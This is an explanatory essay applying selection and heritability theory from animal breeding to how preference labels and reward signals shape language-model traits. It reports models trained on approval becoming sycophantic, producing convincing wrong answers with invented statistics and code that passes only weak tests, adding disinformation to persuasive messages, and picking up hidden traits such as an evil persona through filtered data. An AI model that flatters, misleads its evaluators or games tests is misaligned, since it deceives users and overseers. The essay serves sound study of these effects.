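Two flocks with the same genes can have opposite genetic correlations if the variants of those genes differ in frequency. Suppose two genes have equal effects on growth, but the fast-growth variant of gene A also strengthens the legs, while that of gene B weakens them by the same amount. Each gene contributes to the variances and the covariance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of its fast-growth variant. If both frequencies are 0.5, their contributions to the covariance cancel, and the correlation between growth and leg strength is zero. If the frequency is 0.9 for gene A and still 0.5 for gene B, gene A's contribution drops from 0.25 to 0.09. The correlation is then (0.09 − 0.25)/(0.09 + 0.25) = −0.47, and selection for growth would weaken the legs. If the two frequencies are swapped, the correlation is +0.47, and selection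 for growth would strengthen them.

Dairy cows show a change of this kind over time. Rauw and colleagues cite a review in which data from before 1970 showed little or no association between milk yield and poor fertility, whereas studies after 1975 reported one more often as yields rose. The cause is unclear, and changes in gene frequencies, in the cows' energy budgets or in farm management could all have contributed. The cows' surroundings also matter. Productive Western breeds cannot maintain their yield, health and fertility together in the tropics, where heat, disease and limited feed make extra demands on them.

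For model outputs, the population is the drafts that one model produces for one set of prompts under particular sampling settings. Changing the model, the prompts or the settings can change the side effects. The clearest measured case is the hint experiment, in which the model and the reward stayed the same. A developer who had measured the side effect with hints that were right a quarter of the time would have badly mispredicted it for hints that were right half the time.

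Pooling replies to different prompts can create a correlation that does not exist among the replies to any one prompt. Suppose that replies about transport get an average score of 6 from the reward model and contain two unsupported claims each, while replies about recipes average 4 and contain none. Within each subject, the score is then unrelated to the number of claims. If a developer keeps the best reply to each prompt, the average number of claims does not change. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring replies overall, most will be about transport and the average will rise. The correlation that matters therefore depends on the selection rule as well as on the replies.

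Sampling settings affect how much the drafts vary. Lowering the *temperature* setting makes the software choose likely tokens more often. At a very low temperature, the 16 drafts would be almost identical, so the editor's choice could have very little effect. It is hard to predict which correlations would survive among such small differences, so measurements taken at one temperature may not hold at another.

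Measuring the correlation between two traits reliably takes more drafts than most people read. Rauw and colleagues warn that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise, and estimates from small batches of drafts have the same problem. If the true correlation between convincingness and overstatement is 0.3, an estimate from 16 drafts has a standard error of about 0.23, so the editor could easily find no correlation. With 400 drafts, the standard error falls below 0.05, but the editor would have to score all 400 for both traits, including drafts nobody would consider printing.

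## What human judges select for and which faults have grown

Preference datasets record many thousands of choices between model replies, so researchers can find out which traits are more common in the replies people choose. It is harder to tell which of those traits the judges respond to and which merely occur alongside them. In the 1980s, evolutionary biologists developed a method for separating the two.

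### Separating direct from indirect selection

The wool farmer who slightly preferred small sheep chose animals that were 0.1 standard deviations larger than average, because large sheep tend to be woolly. By the same arithmetic, the chosen sheep were 0.38 standard deviations woollier. Someone who knows these two selection differentials, and the correlation of 0.6 between size and wool, can work back to what the farmer wanted:

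selection gradient for size = (0.10 − 0.6 × 0.38)/(1 − 0.6²) = −0.2

The numerator subtracts the part of the size difference that comes from choosing woolly sheep. The denominator corrects for the overlap between the two traits.

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, extended this calculation to any number of traits. Let S be the list of selection differentials, β the list of selection gradients, and P the table of variances and covariances among the traits as measured. Each differential is the sum of a trait's own gradient and the gradients of all the other traits, weighted by their covariances with it, so S = Pβ. Solving for the gradients gives:

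β = P⁻¹S

This is the same as a multiple regression of each individual's relative success on its traits.

One of their examples used 94 shield bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive and 55 dead. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, reproduces the results, here in standard deviations:

| Body part | Selection differential | Selection gradient |
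|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | +0.58 |
| Scutellum (a plate on the back) | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 |

The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the whole sample, even though a large thorax apparently helped a bug survive. The storm killed bugs with long wings, and long wings usually come with a large thorax (correlation 0.71). The wing therefore contributes 0.71 × (−0.74) = −0.53 to the thorax's differential. The scutellum contributes −0.10 and the head −0.02. Adding the thorax's own +0.58 gives −0.07, which matches the measured figure apart from rounding.

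The method requires no knowledge of inheritance. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, considers this separation of selection from inheritance the lasting legacy of the 1983 paper. For AI outputs, this means researchers can measure selection in a set of preference labels before anyone trains a model on them.

Svensson also describes a long dispute over whether the gradients show causes. If bugs with large thoraxes also had more body fat, and the fat kept them alive, the regression would make thorax size look like the cause. Regression can correct only for measured traits. It is also less reliable when two traits almost always occur together, because few individuals then have one without the other.

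### Finding the traits in a preference dataset

To apply this method to preference labels, researchers first need a list of traits. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds them automatically. The researchers represented each reply in a pair as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what distinguished the replies, for example "uses emojis". A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the feature only if the second model's judgements agreed with the feature's actual values more than chance would explain.

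Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets. Four contain ratings from people who talked to or evaluated chatbots: votes from LMArena (the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena), Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and two collections about values, PRISM and Community Alignment. A fifth uses upvotes on Reddit comments. They gave less attention to the last two, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, so the results are weak evidence of whether people prefer accurate replies.

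Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the replies in a pair differ in the relevant trait, and expressed if the trait predicts which reply people choose.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much measurable preferences depend on where the replies come from. Both projects asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four replies that reflected diverse values, and those replies differ more in subject matter, such as whether they discuss social justice. The same annotator would therefore have selected for different things in the two projects. A developer can check how the replies differ before paying for any labels.

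### What people preferred

Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding word count constant. The table shows some of these estimates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
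| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives no personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 | 10% |
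| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

Some preferences conflict across datasets. LMArena's visitors voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred replies that turned down violent or illegal requests. Reddit and LMArena users favored jokes, but HH-RLHF's annotators disfavored them. Developers often mix such datasets, and opposite preferences may then partly cancel out.

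People also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a reply's win rate by 48 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues mention. Yet they estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. A single model trained on all the labels would learn the majority's preference.

This regression is less thorough than Lande and Arnold's. Movva and colleagues tested the features one at a time and held only length constant, so the +19 for formatting may partly reflect other qualities of well-formatted replies. As a check, they ran a joint regression on the ten strongest features in each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 47 still predicted people's choices, so most of them are not just stand-ins for one another.

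The figures leave out any increase in formatting that comes from selection for length, so they are also not forecasts of how a model will change. They are more useful for deciding what to change in the instructions to labellers.

Movva and colleagues caution that they cannot be sure any of these features influences the judges, but they add that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them". Sustainability is a good example. When the researchers read the replies, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so the annotators were probably right to prefer the other reply. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

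The preference against refusals on LMArena is more worrying. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one reply correctly declined a toxic request, and people overwhelmingly chose the other, which often complied. The researchers trained a reward model with three billion parameters on the original votes, and others on versions with up to 1,000 of these choices reversed. On a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of several replies, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing 1,000 votes raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas such as mathematics and following instructions.

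Only the labels differed between these reward models, so the votes must have caused most of the difference in safety. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although nobody trained a chatbot with either reward model. The reversed votes also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Length and favourite words

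Movva and colleagues held length constant because earlier studies had found that people often prefer longer replies. This preference may be partly reasonable, since longer replies can contain more useful detail. But training can make replies longer than is useful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model using upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The model's replies became longer and worse. Selection for quality alone cannot explain the extra length, so the judges, or the reward model that imitated them, must have overrated long replies or rewarded length itself.

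Chatbots also overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) looked for the cause by comparing two versions of Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. One was trained only on raw text, and the other was also trained on instructions and preference labels. Juzek and Ward gave each version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had it write the rest.

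The second version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the first, a 29-fold increase. The largest increase was for "nuanced", which became about 84 times as common, though that figure is imprecise because the first version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The second version used 814 words significantly more than the first did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the people who wrote the abstracts did.

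Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like these words. They had Llama write many abstracts from the same notes and formed 30 pairs of similar length, one abstract with many of the suspect words and one with few. They excluded abstracts with words such as "delve" that participants might have recognized as signs of AI. They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire labellers there. After dropping careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. People chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

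Chance could easily produce this difference from 50%. A simple test finds it highly significant, but that test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between texts. It gives the same average, and its reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

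Even if the preference is real, it looks too weak to explain the change in Llama. In a reward model, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1. If training worked perfectly, it would multiply the odds of the preferred text by e^(0.1β), where β is the strength of optimization. With β = 10, the odds of the wordier abstract would rise about 2.6-fold. A 29-fold increase would need a β of about 35, even if a single word accounted for the whole preference. This rough comparison suggests that Meta's labellers had stronger preferences than the participants or that other parts of the training contributed. The two versions of Llama also differ in their instruction and safety training.

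It is also uncertain why labellers would favour these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that labellers who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, which would make word choice a trait that accompanies the judge's errors. Labellers may also like the words, perhaps because the labellers are young and most of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots. People chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word that increased most in Llama, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Readers may now mark that word down, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a new test.

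### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

By 2023, Sharma and colleagues had reported that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, and that people sometimes approve flawed replies because the replies flatter them. The best-known case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

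Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It also believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

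Such a change could make a model sycophantic even if neither signal is a new kind of signal. Suppose that agreement with the user has a covariance of −0.2 with the primary signal and +0.3 with the thumbs-up rating. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the covariance of agreement with the combined reward is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.10, so light training makes the model less agreeable. With equal weights, the covariance is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.05, and the same training makes the model more agreeable.

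Users' tastes then affected the update a second time. Before a release, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares it with the current model on measures including thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. The update did better in these tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release check for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had liked it. If users overrate agreeable replies, testing the model on the same kind of users cannot correct the mistake, because it selects for agreement again.

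Users most likely rewarded sycophancy because they liked the agreement itself. Some may also have rated a reply highly because it repeated a mistake of their own, in which case their errors favoured sycophancy too. Either explanation fits the tests in which public reward models favoured agreement on 30–40% of prompts.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial individually, and the company said only that each "may have played a part". It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no version of the model trained without the thumbs-up signal. The case shows that a major developer can select for an unwanted trait, or at least fail to notice it, while its measures of user approval improve, but not how much users'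 ratings contributed.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. In their first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. They trained it with two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, the model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest available tests. They designed this reward to imitate how student programmers checked code, which was mostly with two or three simple tests of their own.

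The researchers then had people judge the outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
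| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The proportion of correct outputs barely changed. Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence, which exposed the errors. Afterwards, the arguments were more coherent and the invented evidence more convincing. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The wrong programs had fewer obvious mistakes and were harder to read. One passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the evaluators' first test.

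This fault occurs alongside the judge's errors. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. It reports that the experiment's code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before the model read it, and estimates that this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could favour correct answers only by luck and could select only for how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which could have made the programs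 dense and hard to read for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used votes from Chatbot Arena. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and showed the passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they used the newer model but withheld the passages, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall as it had in their copy of the original setup.

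The first author of the original study told them that the missing passages were intentional, because the judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the full text either. The paper does not mention this. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether labellers can typically check the answers they judge. In practice, some can and some cannot. When they can, they select for correctness as well as plausibility, and otherwise they select mostly for plausibility.

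In the new experiment, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so they did not find out whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on hired annotators' judgements.

### Selling, campaigning and posting

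In many uses of AI, the judge is an audience that never sees the facts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated three such audiences: shoppers reading sales pitches, voters reading campaign statements, and social media users reading posts about the news. Two open models with eight billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each wrote pairs of messages about the same product, candidate or news article. A panel of 20 simulated people, played by the language model GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, then voted for one message in each pair. El and Zou trained each model to imitate its winning messages, a form of best-of-2 selection. A second method also trained it to predict what the panel thought of each message.

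Another language model, GPT-4o, checked messages about new products, candidates and articles against the source material and marked the faulty ones. The table shows the percentage of messages marked faulty before and after training on the winners.

| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 → 1.43 | 2.28 → 2.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 → 30.01 | 23.02 → 24.45 |
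| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 → 6.97 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 → 1.69 | 0.98 → 1.24 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 3.97 | 7.78 → 6.64 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Some faults are clear, as when a sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone although the product description did not mention the material. Others are borderline, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

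El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which make small changes look large. Their most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts under the second training method. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results the two numbers come from different training methods.

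Several of the increases are small enough to be chance. If each rate comes from the 1,024 products or articles set aside for testing, Qwen's misrepresentations went from about nine pitches to about 15. Random variation in counts this small is about five, so the 57% increase is weak evidence of a real change. Sales also barely improved, with the trained model winning 50.1% of contests against the untrained one. The rise in Qwen's posts containing disinformation, from about 17 to 41, is much too large to be chance. The consistent direction of the other results is also some evidence for an effect, though a modest one.

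Disinformation in Llama's posts fell with both training methods, and fell further with the second, to 5.53%. The audience was the same as for Qwen, so whether disinformation rises or falls depends on which traits go together in a model's own messages as well as on the audience's tastes. Llama's winning posts may have been more accurate than its losing ones. El and Zou could have checked this by counting faults in the winning and losing messages before training, but they report no such comparison.

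The judge's errors probably explain this too, because the panel could not have known that the silicone was invented. A simulated panel may not share people's tastes, so the researchers showed real people 925 pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training with the second method. People preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times (56%), so the gain in appeal carried over to real shoppers. The comparison did not measure whether false claims caused this preference.

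### Selection for accuracy

The same judgements that reward faults also reward good qualities. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between the students' approval and whether a program was correct was 0.49. This is strong compared with the examples in earlier sections, and selection by these students would normally make correct programs more common. The readers who had three minutes for a long passage did only slightly better than guessing, so their choices would improve accuracy much less.

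The repeated experiment by Chandna and colleagues is even better evidence. Its reward model was trained on votes by Chatbot Arena's visitors, who clearly liked bold headings and disliked refusals, according to the data. Once that reward model was given the passage, training on its scores raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Popular votes can therefore contain useful information about which answers are right, as well as preferences a developer would rather not pass on.

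People do not always prefer replies with these faults. On Reddit, a critical stance made a reply more likely to win. LMArena's visitors slightly disfavoured chatbots that falsely claimed to be able to generate images, and PRISM's annotators preferred a neutral tone on religion and politics. Whether human selection makes a model more flattering or more reckless depends on who judges, what they can check and how the candidate replies differ, so a developer cannot assume that it generally does.

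### Whether the choices caused the change

Most of the evidence for growing faults comes from comparing a model before and after training. More than one thing changes between the two versions, as it does between an old breed of chicken and a modern one, so the comparison alone can't show which change caused a fault to grow. This weakness affects the evidence on both Llama's favourite words and the GPT-4o update.

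El and Zou controlled for more, but they compared their trained models only with untrained ones. Training a model on its own messages could change its behaviour even if the audience had no influence. They could have tested for this by training another copy on messages picked at random from the same pairs. That copy would serve as a control, like an unselected flock, and the difference between the two trained models would show the effect of the audience's choices. The experiment would take little extra work, since the discarded messages already exist.

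The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only the judgements. Wen and colleagues replaced a flawed reward with true correctness, and Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 votes. The fault shrank in both cases, so the original judgements were at least partly responsible. Both experiments used models with at most seven billion parameters, and the second tested only a reward model.

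## How chosen outputs change the next model

A person's choice among outputs changes a model only if someone trains on it. A developer can fine-tune the model on the chosen drafts, or train a reward model on the choices and then train the language model towards high scores. The two methods differ in how much of the chosen drafts' advantage they pass on to the next model.

### Realized heritability

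After a round of selection, breeders often calculate heritability by dividing the response R by the selection differential S. They call the result the *realized heritability*. For the wool flock it was 0.3 kg divided by 1 kg, or 0.3.

A developer can do the same with a model. In the example of the 16 drafts, 10% of all drafts and 22% of the chosen ones contained an unsupported claim, so S is 12 percentage points. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on a few thousand chosen drafts, then sends the old and new models the same requests at the same temperature. If the share of drafts with an unsupported claim rises from 10% in the old model to 19% in the new one, R is 9 percentage points and R/S is 0.75.

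As a control, the developer should train a second copy on drafts picked at random. If that copy's rate is 11%, the editor's choices account for only 8 points and the ratio falls to 0.67. With 1,000 drafts from each trained copy, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.13. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published figures. It divides a student model's shift in a trait by the shift in the teacher model it imitated, and reports ratios from 0.25 to 0.61 for the most strongly altered teachers.

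In theory, fine-tuning should give a ratio of R to S of 1. It adjusts the model to raise the average log-probability of the chosen drafts, and that average is highest when the model produces each draft as often as it occurs among the chosen ones. Any trait measurable from the text then has the same mean in the new model as among the chosen drafts. The ratio is lower in sheep partly because some differences between parents come from their pasture, which lambs do not inherit. Whatever made a draft unusual is in its text, which the model learns to imitate.

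If the trait is the judge's own score, the judge's mistakes, like the pasture, affect the trait but are not inherited. The unreliable editor's top-scoring draft of 16 scored 2.5 points above average, but 1.25 of those points came from scoring errors. A model that imitated such drafts perfectly would write new ones that the same editor scored only 1.25 points above the old average, which is a realized heritability of 0.5.

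In practice, fine-tuning usually stops before the imitation is perfect, which lowers the ratio. Sampling settings can raise it above 1. If a model has learned to use a phrase 60% of the time and a single alternative the other 40%, halving the temperature raises the phrase's share to 69%. The developer therefore has to use the same settings for the candidates and the new model's drafts.

The ratio R/S means less for training through a reward model, because the developer can set it almost at will. Picking the better of two drafts gives an S of 0.56 standard deviations. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, ideal RLHF of strength β raises the average reward by β. At β = 2, R/S would be 2/0.56, or 3.6, but a heritability cannot exceed 1. Comparing the side effect with the gain in reward is more informative. If the tendency to overstate correlates at 0.3 with the reward,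 it should rise by 0.3 standard deviations for every standard deviation of reward gained. A much larger rise would mean that something besides this correlation was also causing it.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case from a commercial model, in which the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though neither figure seemed alarming at the time.

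Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT let users choose. Its system prompt, the text that software places before a conversation, instructed the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

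The system prompt could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Differences in subject matter cannot explain this result, because the outputs compared were for the same task. When a reward signal favors a trait in this way, weak optimization makes the trait more common.

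The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in samples with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. For instance, if the rate rose from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 with the prompt, it might rise from 1 in 5,000 to 5 in 5,000 without it.

Developers also reuse model outputs as training data, which gave the habit another way into later models. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Fine-tuning on such data passes on the habit without any further preference for goblins, because the model learns to imitate the data.

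The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent. The increase in GPT-5.5 could come from the reused outputs, the reward itself, or both, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

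A reward signal, not a person, selected the goblins. OpenAI does not explain how it built the signal or whether the signal drew on human preferences, so the case is only indirect evidence about human choices. The company also reports no comparison model trained without the reward. Still, it measured how much the reward favored the goblins within tasks and tracked the trait's rise during training, which is much more than it published about the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

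### Change on prompts where nobody selected

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, cannot explain why goblins also appeared in answers outside the Nerdy personality. The reward did not apply to those answers, so S, the strength of selection, was zero, and R, the resulting change, should have been zero too. The equation also cannot explain the experiment with arithmetic hints, where models followed wrong hints on questions where doing so could never have been rewarded.

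Cattle breeders face a partly similar problem when they select animals for growth on rich feed and then keep the offspring on poor grass. They can treat growth in the two settings as two traits with a genetic correlation, which they estimate by raising relatives in both settings. But answers given with and without the Nerdy prompt have no equivalent of these relatives. The model draws the answers independently, so they have no covariance to measure, although they are linked through the network that produces both.

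The Price equation still holds for the other prompts, as in the tests by Soubki and colleagues, but its weights for those prompts are known only after the training step.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that needs only the starting model. Let B be some tendency of the model on other prompts, such as how strongly it prefers elephants to tigers. For each output c that the model writes in training, let A(c) be its score relative to the rest of its group. Let k(c) be the rise in the log-probability of c when someone adjusts the network slightly in the direction that increases B. One small training step then changes B by an amount proportional to:

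Σ A(c) · k(c)

The scores within a group average zero, so the sum is a covariance between score and k. The effect is symmetrical, so if pushing the model towards B makes an output more likely, making that output more likely also pushes the model towards B. Mentions of goblins would spread this way if adjusting the network to mention goblins in ordinary answers also made the Nerdy answers with goblins more likely. This seems plausible, though nobody has published the calculation.

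The formula covers one step, and Kim and Choi caution that their training software rescales the adjustments, so it is a diagnostic for the first step and does not describe the whole run. For longer training, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a simpler pattern. It compares how often a fine-tuned model shows a persona on the kind of question used in training with how often it does so on other kinds. When each rate is converted into a position on a bell curve, the relationship between the two is often a straight line.

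Suppose a trait rises from 10% to 50% of answers on the training questions, a move of 1.28 standard deviations. If the line had a slope of 0.5, the trait would move by 0.64 standard deviations on other questions, enough to raise a rate of 5% to about 16%. The slope is partly analogous to a genetic correlation in breeding, but it depends on how the developer trains the model. For unsafe personas, the line was steeper when fine-tuning changed only early layers of the network than when it changed only later ones.

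### Traits that readers cannot see in the data

A developer could find goblins in GPT-5.5's training data by searching for them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which no reader would find it, and called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

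A student model can pick up a teacher model's traits by imitating its outputs on unrelated data, but generally only if the two start from the same model or behave very similarly. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why: if both start from the same network, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the goal on which the teacher was trained. For example, training a teacher to prefer cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes, so a student that imitates those numbers can pick up the preference.

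The teacher in that experiment writes the data, whereas a curator only chooses among outputs. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choosing alone can pass on a trait. A neutral model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. Another copy of the same model acted as judge and scored each list by how much more likely the list became when the judge was instructed to love cats. The researchers then trained the neutral model to favour the highest-scoring lists over the lowest-scoring ones, using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. The model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. When they swapped the labels, so that training favoured the lowest-scoring lists, the preference fell by 7.9 points. The results were weaker for pandas,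 and consistent results across animals were hard to get.

Kim and Choi found the same effect with GRPO, in which the student sees only scores for its own outputs. They ran 48 versions of the experiment with different models, animals and kinds of text, excluded two, and established transfer in 17. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between two judges with different favourite animals, the transfer disappeared. They also found part of the mechanism, which was that judges scoring lists of invented words favoured words that shared letters with their animal's name. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7% and often leaving the student's answers unchanged.

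These judges were language models, and most shared their student's starting network. With judges from another model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer, because those judges' preference led them to favour different strings. A human judge has even less in common with the student, so an editor who loves cats is unlikely to pass that on by choosing among lists of numbers. Choosing among ordinary text may be more likely to pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference data by how well it agrees with a model instructed to have some trait. According to Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, researchers have used this method to give models a favourite animal, a different language and an evil persona, all by selecting existing text rather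 than writing any for the purpose.

Checking the content of training data doesn't stop traits from passing from one model to the next. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. The preference for dolphins in a student model trained on the paraphrases rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Related traits can change too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often became more likely to name related colours as well as the teacher's favourite.

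Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning matters much in practice. The experiments with open models mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original unchanged. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt. A student model trained with its usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. An effect this sensitive to the training method and prompt is unlikely to explain most side effects of curation, although many developers do fine-tune with LoRA.

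### Forecasting from the data

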